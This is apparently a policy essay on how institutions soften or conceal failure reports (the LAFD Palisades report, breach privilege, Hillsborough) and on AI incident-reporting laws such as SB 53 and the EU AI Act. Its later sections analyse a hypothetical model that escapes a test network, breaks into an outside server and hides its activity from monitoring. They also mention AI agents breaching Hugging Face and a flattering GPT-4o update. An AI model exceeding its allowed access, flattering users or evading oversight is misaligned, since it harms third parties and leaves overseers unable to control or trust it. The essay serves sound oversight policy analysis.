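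This reply is a convincing reason to withhold the names of people who file reports, but not the patterns in what they report. A few accounts scattered among more than a million reports are easy to miss. A published count of 85 near-collisions at one airport would have been hard for the FAA to ignore, and regulators could publish such counts without identifying anyone who had reported.

Regulators could also be required to say what they did about the warnings they receive. When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, federal law requires a written reply within 90 days. There is no such requirement for NASA's alerts. Denmark has gone partway. Since 2004, its regulator's anonymised annual report has described how the regulator responded to incidents as well as counting them. But the regulator writes the report itself, so outsiders would still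 need the underlying data to know whether it had left out a warning it ignored.

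## Inquiries, after-action reports and what they leave out

A public records request brought out the drafts of the Los Angeles Fire Department's report on the Palisades fire, which eventually let outsiders check the report in a way they cannot check the Danish regulator's.

### Seven drafts of the Palisades report

Within a week of the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Los Angeles Fire Department had not called in all its available crews or stationed extra engines in Pacific Palisades, a practice known as pre-deployment, although forecasters had warned of dangerous winds. Less than two months after the fire, Mayor Karen Bass removed the fire chief, Kristin Crowley, citing the failure to keep the outgoing shift on duty. The department's most embarrassing decision was therefore already public when it set up a working group in March 2025 to write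 its after-action report. The Los Angeles Times' *LAFD leaders tried to cover up Palisades fire mistakes* (2025) reports that one captain recommended for the group tried to make sure its members would be free to follow the facts.

By July, senior officers were worried about how the public would receive the report. Goldberg's *LAFD chief admits Palisades Fire report was softened to protect leadership* quotes an email in which one of them, Kairi Brown, called it the "most pressing crisis" facing a new crisis management group. The department also hired a public relations firm, and a charity that supports the department paid the $65,000 bill (Tchekmedyian and Ellis, 2026, *LAFD gets some media relations lessons*).

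Battalion Chief Kenneth Cook, who wrote the report, gave a final draft to the interim fire chief, Ronnie Villanueva, in August. The department published a different version on 8 October. That day, Cook wrote to Villanueva that he could not endorse it because some of the deletions "alter the conclusions originally presented" (quoted in CTIF, *Highly unprofessional*, 2026).

The public learned of the changes on 20 December, when the Los Angeles Times reported on seven drafts it had obtained. The department posted the drafts on its website on 31 December. The accompanying notice, LAFD's *Palisades After-Action Review Report* (2025), cautioned that drafts are working documents and that releasing them without context could mislead people. The table compares some of the passages, using the list in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Bass' office denies altering Palisades Fire after-action report*.

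| Subject | Earlier draft | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The decision "did not align" with the department's policy for days of high fire danger | The number of engine companies "went above and beyond the standard LAFD pre-deployment matrix" |
| Effect of calling in more staff | Recalling off-duty firefighters would have let the department staff all its remaining engines | The department "balanced fiscal responsibility with proper preparation" |
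| Crews on the day | Some waited more than an hour for an assignment | No such passage |
| Section heading | "Failures" | "Primary challenges" |

The change in the first row matters more than the change of heading because it reverses the diagnosis. If commanders broke a sound policy, the department needs to make them follow it, but if they did more than the policy required and still had too few engines, the policy is too weak. A fire chief in another city who read only the published report would conclude that the policy was at fault.

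The damage to the recommendations was smaller. The published report had 42 recommendations. Circling the News' *LAFD's Palisades Fire After-Action Report Hides Truth* counts 74 recommendations and lessons in the first draft, but some of the difference could come from merging similar items. The department says it has since made extra staffing mandatory on days of high fire danger, which would help whichever diagnosis is right.

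The published version also kept much of the criticism. Firehouse's *Edits to Palisades Fire After-Action Report Raise Questions* (2025) notes that it still described confused leadership and chief officers with little or no experience of such a complex incident. Cook's objection greatly weakens the department's warning about drafts, which would be a reasonable defence if the only evidence were two wordings of the same sentence. In January 2026 the new chief, Jaime Moore, abandoned that defence and told the fire commission that multiple drafts "were edited to soften language and reduce explicit criticism of department leadership". Tchekmedyian and Goldberg report in *LAFD chief says he won’t investigate edits that softened Palisades Fire report* that a week later he said he would not try to find out who was responsible.

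### Who wanted the changes, and why

The Los Angeles Times' *Bass directed watering down of Palisades fire after-action report, sources say* (February 2026) attributed the changes to the mayor. Two anonymous sources said that Bass had read an early draft, told Villanueva that it could expose the city to legal liability, and wanted key findings removed or softened. Neither source claimed to have heard her say so. Their information came from two people close to her, one of whom had spoken to both sources, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Both confidants reportedly said they would testify under oath.

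Bass's office called the story false, saying she had reviewed an early draft and asked only that the department check its accuracy on matters such as weather and the budget. The president of the fire commission, whom Bass appointed, recalled Villanueva telling her that a draft had gone to the mayor's office for "refinements". She did not know what they were but was satisfied that the "material findings" had not changed. Bass's office also argued that she had no motive, since she had dismissed Crowley over pre-deployment. This is a good argument about her reputation, because the original draft would have vindicated her, but it is weaker on liability, because residents could sue the city regardless of who had been in charge of the fire department. Villanueva has declined to comment, and without his account or the confidants' sworn testimony the claim remains unproven.

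The department's fear of bad publicity is much better documented. The Los Angeles Times' *Confidential memo reveals how LAFD tried shielding Mayor Bass from fire fallout* (2026) describes a 13-page plan, last updated the day before publication, to protect Bass, the city and the department from "reputational harm". The plan proposed closed-door briefings to "minimize tough Q&A". If the report leaked early, officials and consultants were to meet within the hour. The plan does not show that the consultants changed the findings, and it is not in itself evidence of blame avoidance in the report. But the July emails show that senior officers were thinking about their audience before Cook had handed in his draft.

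The report's largest omission was the Lachman fire, a small blaze on 1 January that rekindled six days later, which it barely mentioned. Firefighters had complained that the ground was still smouldering when a battalion chief ordered them to pick up their hoses. At least one chief in the department's risk management section knew about the complaints for months. The Los Angeles Times reported the complaints in late October 2025, after seeing the firefighters' private text messages.

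Victims' lawsuits may have given the city a reason to say less in its report, but they also produced some of the best evidence of what the report left out. In sworn testimony, firefighter Scott Pike said he had seen red hot coals, told a superior and then dropped the matter. "The captains don't want to hear that," he explained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAFD's culture of obedience runs deep* (2026). Firefighters who speak up can be posted to a station far from home.

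Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an outside investigation from the Fire Safety Research Institute. Its 724-page report, published in October 2026, found that the fire department had failed to act on several warnings about the Lachman fire and had no comprehensive procedure for confirming that a wildland fire was out. It also found no sign that the department had checked the burn area as the winds approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026). A year earlier, a department spokesman had described such smouldering fires as "extremely difficult to detect". After the report, the department said "We accept those findings" and that it was using drones and thermal imaging to confirm that fires were out, the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAFD acknowledges missteps in Palisades fire following independent investigation* (2026).

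This change followed new leadership as well as press exposure, and Moore was conceding mistakes made before he was chief. "He's not going to take any heat. It wasn't him," a Palisades resident told Goldberg. But a new chief's clean start does not fully explain the January admission, because in November 2025, only weeks into the job, Moore had criticised the press over the Lachman story.

In December 2026 the state auditor found that the department had left 28 available engines unstaffed before the fire. The auditor, citing the department's own after-action report, attributed this to perceived financial constraints rather than the factors in the department's staffing criteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). A well-informed reader could evidently still infer roughly what Cook had meant from "fiscal responsibility".

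Officials had a motive to soften the report because they expected public attention, but publicity later undid much of the softening. That reversal depended on an author who objected in writing, insiders who talked to reporters, and a state law that let outsiders request the drafts. If any one of these had been missing, the published version might still be the official history. Public records laws do not cover private companies, and many companies have learned to avoid creating such drafts.

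### Breach investigations with nothing in writing

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines what happens to the investigation of a cyber breach when the company expects a lawsuit. It draws on interviews with more than sixty people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators.

American companies have two main ways to withhold documents from people who sue them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, such as which server an intruder used, and neither reliably protects a technical report the company would have commissioned anyway. A lawyer who wants to protect the report therefore tries to make the investigation look like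 part of her legal work.

This affects who investigates and what they can say. Lawyers may choose a forensic firm that does not know the company's network, because hiring its regular security contractor would make the work look routine. They may restrict contact between the investigators and the company's staff, tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and limit who can read the findings. Some prefer no written report. *Lessons Lost* (2023), a companion study by Woods, Rainer Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz, found that the extra contracts and communication rules also slowed the response.

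Suppose an intruder gets in through the account of a contractor who left two years ago. The investigators tell the company's lawyer by phone, and someone closes the account. The team that manages 300 other contractor accounts never learns why, so it has no reason to check the others.

The lawyers are responding to court decisions. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to give its customers' lawyers the report by Mandiant, a security firm. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this sort of work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The case for making the bank hand over the report rested partly on its having shared the findings with people who could use them.

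Interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. Investigators also have a professional grievance against lawyers who tell them not to write things down, which may bias their answers. The study did not compare later breaches at companies that got a full written report with those at companies that did not, so the harm to security is plausible but unmeasured.

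Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose separating confidentiality from a lawyer's involvement, so that a company could keep its investigators' findings out of court without crippling the investigation. The rule that keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of damages suits has a similar purpose, but the board publishes its reports. A company with the proposed privilege might still publish nothing, and its customers would find it harder to prove negligence. Whether the privilege is worthwhile depends on what companies must disclose in return.

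### Hillsborough and a duty of candour

British campaigners have instead sought to make concealment by public officials a crime. Their case rests largely on the Hillsborough disaster of 15 April 1989, when a crush at a football ground in Sheffield fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. During the disaster, the police commander, David Duckenfield, told football officials that fans had forced open a gate that he himself had ordered officers to open.

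The Hillsborough Independent Panel reported in 2012 that 164 police statements had been substantively changed before they reached the official inquiry. In 116 of them, the changes removed or altered comments unfavourable to the police. Lord Justice Taylor, who led the inquiry, still concluded within four months of the disaster that its main cause was a failure of police control. But the story that fans were to blame persisted for decades after his report, and it was 2016 before an inquest jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

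Two retired officers and a former solicitor for the force stood trial in 2021 over the amended statements. The judge stopped the case because Taylor's inquiry had no statutory powers and so was not, in law, part of the course of public justice. Changing statements meant for the inquiry therefore could not amount to perverting the course of public justice.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, would close much of this gap. The UK government introduced it in September 2025. It would require public authorities and officials to come forward with relevant information and help inquiries, inquests and some other investigations. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly failed to do so could face up to two years in prison. The bill would also create an offence of misleading the public. In January 2026, after the bill's committee stage in the House of Commons, the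 government postponed the next stage. Bereaved families had objected to an amendment that gave the heads of the intelligence services control over what their officers could disclose.

A law like this would work better against some kinds of softening than others. A court could test a department's claim to have exceeded a policy when the policy's author thought the department had broken it. It would have much more trouble judging an editor's preference for "primary challenges" over "failures". Criminal penalties could also make officials consult lawyers before they write anything, as companies do after a breach, though under the bill silence would also be risky once an inquiry had begun.

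England has had a narrower duty of candour in health care since 2014. NHS trusts must tell patients, or their families, about certain incidents that caused significant harm, apologise, and follow up in writing. The penalties have been small and rare. The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the duty, issued its first fine, of £1,250, in 2019. It first prosecuted a trust in 2020, in the case of a patient in Plymouth who died after an endoscopy, which cost the trust £12,565 including legal costs.

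There is little evidence that the legal duty of candour has changed behaviour. When the health department asked for views in 2024, many respondents complained that trusts applied the duty inconsistently or treated it as a formality, though people with bad experiences are the most likely to respond. Bill Kirkup's 2022 report on maternity care in East Kent described a trust that was still responding to concerns with denial well after the duty took effect in 2014. This shows that a legal duty does not guarantee candour, but the trust might have been even less candid without one.

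Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019) found lower death rates at English hospital trusts where staff reported a more open culture. But the study concerns openness in general, and the causation could run the other way, since a hospital with few avoidable deaths has less to hide. The duty of candour is difficult to test because it began at every NHS trust at once and because conversations that doctors avoid are not recorded. Researchers could have independent clinicians review a random sample of patients' notes for serious harm, then check how many of the affected families received a letter. Doing this for several years before and after 2014, when the duty began, would test its effect much better than counting letters.

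### What happens to recommendations

A candid inquiry can still change little. After the 2018 Woolsey fire, a review gave Los Angeles County 85 recommendations. *Los Angeles County after-action report identifies missteps in Palisades Fire* (Abel, 2026) reports the McChrystal Group's finding that the county had carried out only 30 (35%) by January 2025. Six were still in progress and 15 had no confirmed update. One unfinished recommendation was to settle who decides when residents can return home, and confusion over this recurred in 2025. Another was to have an online donation platform ready for disasters. The county's donation link went live on 11 February, more than a month after the fires began and after public interest had peaked.

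The city fire department reports much higher figures for itself. Moore said in December 2025 that it had adopted about three-quarters of the 42 recommendations in its own report, and by October 2026 the department put the share at 92%. These figures are not comparable with the county's 35%, because an outside reviewer counted the Woolsey recommendations more than five years after they were made, while the fire department is assessing its own progress on a list it wrote. The report behind that list did not examine the Lachman fire in detail, so the department could adopt every recommendation without learning to check that a fire is out.

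Counting recommendations also gives a new form the same weight as a new fleet of engines. A recommendation usually counts as complete once a policy is issued, even if nobody follows it. According to Cook, the department already had a pre-deployment policy that its commanders did not follow.

The Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people on 14 June 2017, shows how long institutions can take to act on a recommendation, even under intense public attention. Eight years earlier, six people had died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. In 2013 the coroner recommended changes by the London Fire Brigade and clearer government guidance on fire safety in buildings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, in 2024, found that the brigade had not learned the lessons of Lakanal House and that the government had not dealt properly with the guidance.

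The inquiry's first report, in October 2019, made 46 recommendations. One was that owners of high-rise blocks should prepare evacuation plans for residents who might need help getting out. Ministers had accepted the recommendations in principle, but in 2022 the Home Office rejected this one as impractical, disproportionate and potentially unsafe. A later government reversed the decision, and regulations requiring a version of the plans took effect in April 2026. An accurate progress table would therefore have listed the same recommendation as accepted, rejected or carried out in modified form, depending on the table's date. The final report added 58 recommendations. In February 2025 the government accepted 49 of them in full and nine in principle, the same status the evacuation plans had before the Home Office rejected them.

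There is no reliable figure for the share of inquiry recommendations that are carried out, because for a long time nobody was responsible for checking. The Institute for Government found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 British inquiries since 1990. In 2024, a House of Lords committee asked for a permanent committee to do the checking. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a public record of recommendations and the government's response to each, and ministers agreed to create one. Los Angeles County supervisors ordered monthly progress reports in September 2026.

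Such records keep some scrutiny going after reporters have moved on. They also include a completion percentage, which risks encouraging agencies to finish the easy items first. The state auditor can partly check progress by testing particular claims without relying on the department's percentage. As of June 2026, for example, the fire department and the water utility had still not begun using a planned system for live hydrant data.

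### What case records can prove

Documents can settle questions about a single case that statistics cannot. The Palisades drafts, Cook's email and Moore's admission together prove that someone softened a public report, over its author's objection, to protect the department's leaders.

They do not show what the department would have written if it had expected no readers. Perhaps Cook's findings would have gone straight to the people who could use them. But Mayor Bass's office said it had pushed for an after-action report, and her spokesman said Crowley had refused to produce one. If so, the realistic alternative to a softened public report was no report, and the criticism that stayed in the report was published because of public pressure.

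These cases also don't show how common softening is. A softened report becomes a case only if somebody exposes it, and a candid one gives reporters no story about editing. If 20 out of 100 agencies soften their reports and reporters discover one in ten of these, readers will hear of two scandals. They would hear of eight if 80 agencies did it, and few would know what to compare either number with. Hillsborough is an extreme example of this selection, since the evidence became public only after families had campaigned for more than twenty years.

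Repetition in the press can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Most accounts of the Palisades edits, including those in the fire service's trade press, trace to reporting by the Los Angeles Times, so their agreement adds little evidence. The case is strong because of the documents and the admission.

A better estimate would start with a random sample of after-action reports from places where outsiders can obtain drafts. Readers who did not know which version came first could score each one for explicit criticism. If reports on heavily covered incidents lost more criticism between draft and publication than reports on similar incidents with little coverage, expected publicity would be a likely cause. The study would work best the first time, because once agencies knew that researchers were collecting drafts, authors might give their sharpest criticisms by phone instead of in writing,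 as forensic investigators already do when a company's lawyer asks them to.

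## What AI incident rules reveal, and to whom

Outsiders could compare the drafts of the Palisades report because California's public records law covers fire departments. AI developers are private companies, and the state laws that make them report serious incidents to the government also exempt those reports from public records requests.

### Five reporting duties

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state about any critical safety incident, which the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as any of these:

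- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

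A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

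The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. Illinois added yearly independent audits, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

One of the EU AI Act's two incident-reporting duties covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and developers can meet it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. The European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

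The Act's other duty requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). This duty was also due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

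| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
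| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred, or 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Redacted audit reports from 2028, anonymised yearly summary by 2029 | Same as New York |
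| EU, general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | No duty to publish reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities | No duty to publish reports | Set by each member state |

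Articles 99 and 101 of the Act set the EU fines. The state laws fine only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no fine if it doesn't. California's maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The EU also asks for much more information than California does. A report to California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Under the EU Code, a developer must give the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It must then send updates every four weeks and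 a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that legislators responded to opponents by narrowing an earlier version of California's law so that some kinds of critical safety incident count only if they cause actual harm. They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of the risks of internal use confidential. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline, but legislators got it reduced to 72 hours and got the reporting duty extended to incidents a company reasonably believes have occurred.

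These thresholds are high. California's electric utilities must report an incident within two hours if it does $200,000 of damage, while the damage threshold for AI is $1 billion, 5,000 times as much. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, its developer would apparently not have to tell the state unless the model had also deceived the developer. Utilities must also report some incidents simply because the press has linked them to a fire, and the state AI laws have no equivalent requirement.

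Federal action could still displace the state laws. A week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding such laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The state laws also let officials accept compliance with a comparable federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California could receive none.

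### A test that escapes its network

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a network it believes is sealed, but a wrong setting leaves a route to the internet. The model guesses a password, enters a software company's server and copies some files before the test ends. Nobody is hurt, and cleanup would cost about $50,000 in staff time. The developer finds out from its own logs a week later. Some real incidents in 2026 were similar.

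On a plain reading, California would not require a report. Nobody stole the model or suffered an injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. A cyberattack carried out without human oversight is one of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise, but a developer must report it only after the catastrophe has happened. The 24-hour deadline makes no difference, because it applies only to incidents that already count as critical.

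The answer could change if the model had disguised its activity to evade the developer's monitoring. It would then have deceived the developer in a test designed to provoke hacking but not deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might say yes, because the model had broken into a stranger's server and hidden the break-in. Another could say no, because guessing one weak password doesn't make an incident with 50 deaths more likely.

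New York and Illinois use the same definitions and would probably reach the same result. But if the model had hidden its activity, the developer would have less time to settle on the convenient interpretation, because the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred.

The EU Code might well require a report within five days, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. But a developer could argue that the duty doesn't cover its unreleased model, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. The AI Office might disagree, since the Code's security measures apply to models still in development. The developer could not use this argument if it were retesting a model it already sold in Europe.

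| Is a report required? | The model used an open route | The model also hid its activity |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| EU, unreleased model | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU, model already on the market | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| EU, high-risk system | No | No |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the software company about the intrusion. Other laws may require the software company to notify its customers or, if it is listed, its investors, but it may not know about the intrusion. The developer knows but has no such duty, and it may fear a lawsuit.

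A report to California would not necessarily help the software company either. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention victims. The episode might eventually appear in the yearly summary as part of a count. A summary with no critical incidents could mean that the year had been safe, or that almost everything that went wrong fell outside the definition.

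The public might learn more when the developer released the model, because the developer would then have to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. State law forbids materially misleading statements about those risks. If the developer judged the escape irrelevant, it could leave it out, but it would break the law if it claimed that no model had ever escaped its test networks.

In Illinois, an auditor might also learn of the incident, because a yearly audit checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. The framework has to explain how the developer identifies critical incidents, so the auditor could ask to see how it classified this one. But the audit does not directly cover the separate duty to report incidents, and the developer can black out parts of the audit report before publishing it.

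### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

California's legislators wrote in the law itself that they kept incident reports secret because disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This concern is more serious for AI than for aviation. A pilot's account of a misheard instruction does not help anyone crash a plane, but an account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone make another model do the same, and competing models may have the same weakness.

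Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold whole reports. A rival would mainly want to know how a developer trains its models, and a useful description of an escape can usually leave that out. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from their published safety documents if they describe what they removed and why. The same procedure could work for incident reports.

The remaining argument is that people report more when their reports stay private, as the fall in Danish aviation reports after 1997 suggests. But the Danish system that later succeeded also protected people from punishment when they reported. A developer that reports to California gets secrecy but no immunity, and the state's attorney general can still sue it for breaking its own safety framework. Companies will probably be less candid under secrecy alone than pilots and controllers were under the Danish system.

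One reason to publish incident reports is that the officials who receive them have little power. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Because the fines are also small, reputational pressure may be the strongest incentive available, and keeping reports secret removes it. Publication can also prompt other companies to look for the same fault, much as OSHA's press releases apparently led neighbouring workplaces to fix their hazards. A software company that read about the escape could check its own logs.

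Incidents can be made public without exposing the people who reported them, as NASA does in its public database. But California's summary will be both anonymised and aggregated, so it could hide which company was involved and what happened.

Anonymity is also harder to provide when there are few developers. On 26 January 2026 LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Three days later Kodama and Chen also named Google and Anthropic among the developers subject to Californian and EU rules. The lists probably differ because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. With either list, a summary that described an unusual incident would make it easy to guess who was responsible. Officials who took anonymity seriously might publish little more than the number of incidents.

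Secrecy is easier to justify for an incident's technical details than for the incident itself. The state could name the developer whose model entered an outside company's server and say whether the route is now closed, without revealing how the model got around its controls.

### Proposals for learning more

Several researchers have proposed collecting reports of near misses as well as harmful incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats events that could have caused harm as incidents. The escaped test would clearly qualify. LawAI makes a related criticism of SB 53, which creates no protected internal channel for employees who warn that a critical safety incident might happen. LawAI argues that such a channel could have encouraged developers to prevent incidents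 as well as report them.

A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm officials with trivial cases. If a developer runs 100,000 tests a month and 1% involve some attempt to get around a restriction, it would file 1,000 reports a month, nearly all about attempts that failed harmlessly. To avoid this, regulators could adapt California's two-tier rule for utilities to AI, requiring a prompt report of anything that reached a system outside the developer's control and a quarterly spreadsheet of attempts that the controls stopped.

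Developers would also need a reason to report honestly. Denmark and the FAA both offer some protection to people who report promptly, and a state could waive penalties for a developer that promptly reported an unintended escape. The waiver should not cover a developer that ignored the same fault after an earlier incident.

An independent investigation body would address a different problem, which is that even an honest report gives only the developer's account. The National Transportation Safety Board is an example from aviation. An AI counterpart would need the right to obtain records, and developers would need to have kept them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation and information about the tools a model used, and give them to investigators on request. It also notes that incident databases built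 from public information miss evidence such as a model's written reasoning. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is similarly concerned that early signs of an incident are often scattered and quickly overwritten.

The Illinois audits provide only part of what an independent incident investigation would. Auditors can see whatever materials they reasonably need, and neither they nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can forbid note-taking. The auditor visits yearly to check compliance, so it may arrive months after an incident, and it is not instructed to find the cause. A permanent investigation body could start sooner, though it would have to compete with developers for experts. LawAI says that California's agencies need specialised expertise even to assess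 the reports they receive under current law.

Delayed publication is meant to limit the security risk without keeping the facts secret forever. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and publish later, commonly after about 90 days, to allow time for a fix. F5's disclosure of its 2025 breach followed roughly this pattern. Choosing a delay is harder for AI, because a developer may be unable to remove a weakness from a model without retraining it, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. A fixed deadline could therefore be too early for some incidents. The better rule is probably to publish after a set period unless an official outside the company approves an extension. Under the state laws, by contrast, the exemption for incident reports has no end date.

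Shared databases would let one developer learn from another's mistakes, whereas United's warning in 1974 did not help TWA. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who find them, and a better way to send the reports to every company that might be affected. Sharing reports this way would be particularly useful when several products use the same model. A database open only to developers would be safer than a public one, but it would do little for the software company in the example, and a developer might hesitate to describe its failures to its competitors.

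These proposals have hardly been tried in AI. Most of the evidence for them comes from aviation and software security, where the people who report, the harms and the available fixes are different. Near-miss reporting seems the easiest to start with because California already has a way to receive reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially.

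### How far the comparison with emergency services holds

An AI developer's managers have as much reason to soften an account of a failure as the Los Angeles Fire Department's leaders did, and companies' lawyers already discourage written reports about data breaches. But the ways to check a developer's account are very different from the ways to check the fire department's.

Thousands of people could see the Eaton fire, and reporters could check official accounts of it against several other records. In the example of the escaped test, the developer holds the model's activity log, its written reasoning and the settings of the test network. The software company has at most a record of an unfamiliar login. If the developer deletes its logs or misreads them, an outsider can do little to reconstruct what happened.

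Developers also classify their own incidents, as English ambulance services did when they decided which calls were life-threatening. The terms developers must apply are even vaguer, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". The EU Code is not much clearer, since Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. A handful of AI incidents a year would also be far too few for the kind of statistical check that exposed altered ambulance response times.

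Many AI incidents will have no visible victim. Survivors and bereaved families kept pressing for answers after the Eaton fire and Hillsborough, but when a model escapes a test and enters a company's systems without doing harm, that company may never know. In such cases, the developer's own staff are the people most likely to object.

SB 53 gives those employees some protection. A developer may not retaliate against any employee who tells the authorities about an incident she reasonably believes it illegally failed to report. But in the simplest version of the example, the developer broke no reporting rule. To be protected, an employee would then have to show that she was responsible for managing such risks and reasonably believed that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. LawAI adds that contractors and outside evaluators, who often run safety tests, have no protection,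 and that the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation. The law covers disclosures to officials and managers but not to the press, which exposed the Palisades edits.

An AI developer that admits a mistake could lose customers to one that has concealed something worse, a risk that a fire department does not face. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, so that honesty does not put a company at a disadvantage. But because customers can leave, publicity also puts more pressure on a developer than on an ambulance service. Competition need not prevent shared reporting, since pilots at competing airlines contribute to a common system.

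It will also be hard to find out whether the new laws work. New York's law takes effect a year after California's, but comparing the two states won't help much because both laws bind largely the same companies. A developer that becomes more careful because of one law will be more careful everywhere. Before-and-after comparisons are not much better, because the models change every few months.

California officials could check how completely developers report intrusions by their AI models into other companies' systems. A company that discovers an intrusion can report it through the state's portal, and officials could then see whether the developer had reported it too. The law currently requires officials to review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The check would also miss incidents that do not meet the law's definition, unless the state began collecting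 reports of near misses.

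## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: disclosure and what followed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not say whose system it was, because the company did not know. The company had already reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not yet know that it had anything to report. Five days later it announced that the intruders were its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

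The table gives the dates of this incident and four others. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | First public disclosure | First changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update flatters users, 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | Users saw it themselves | Users, then OpenAI's chief executive on 27 April | Update withdrawn from 28 April |
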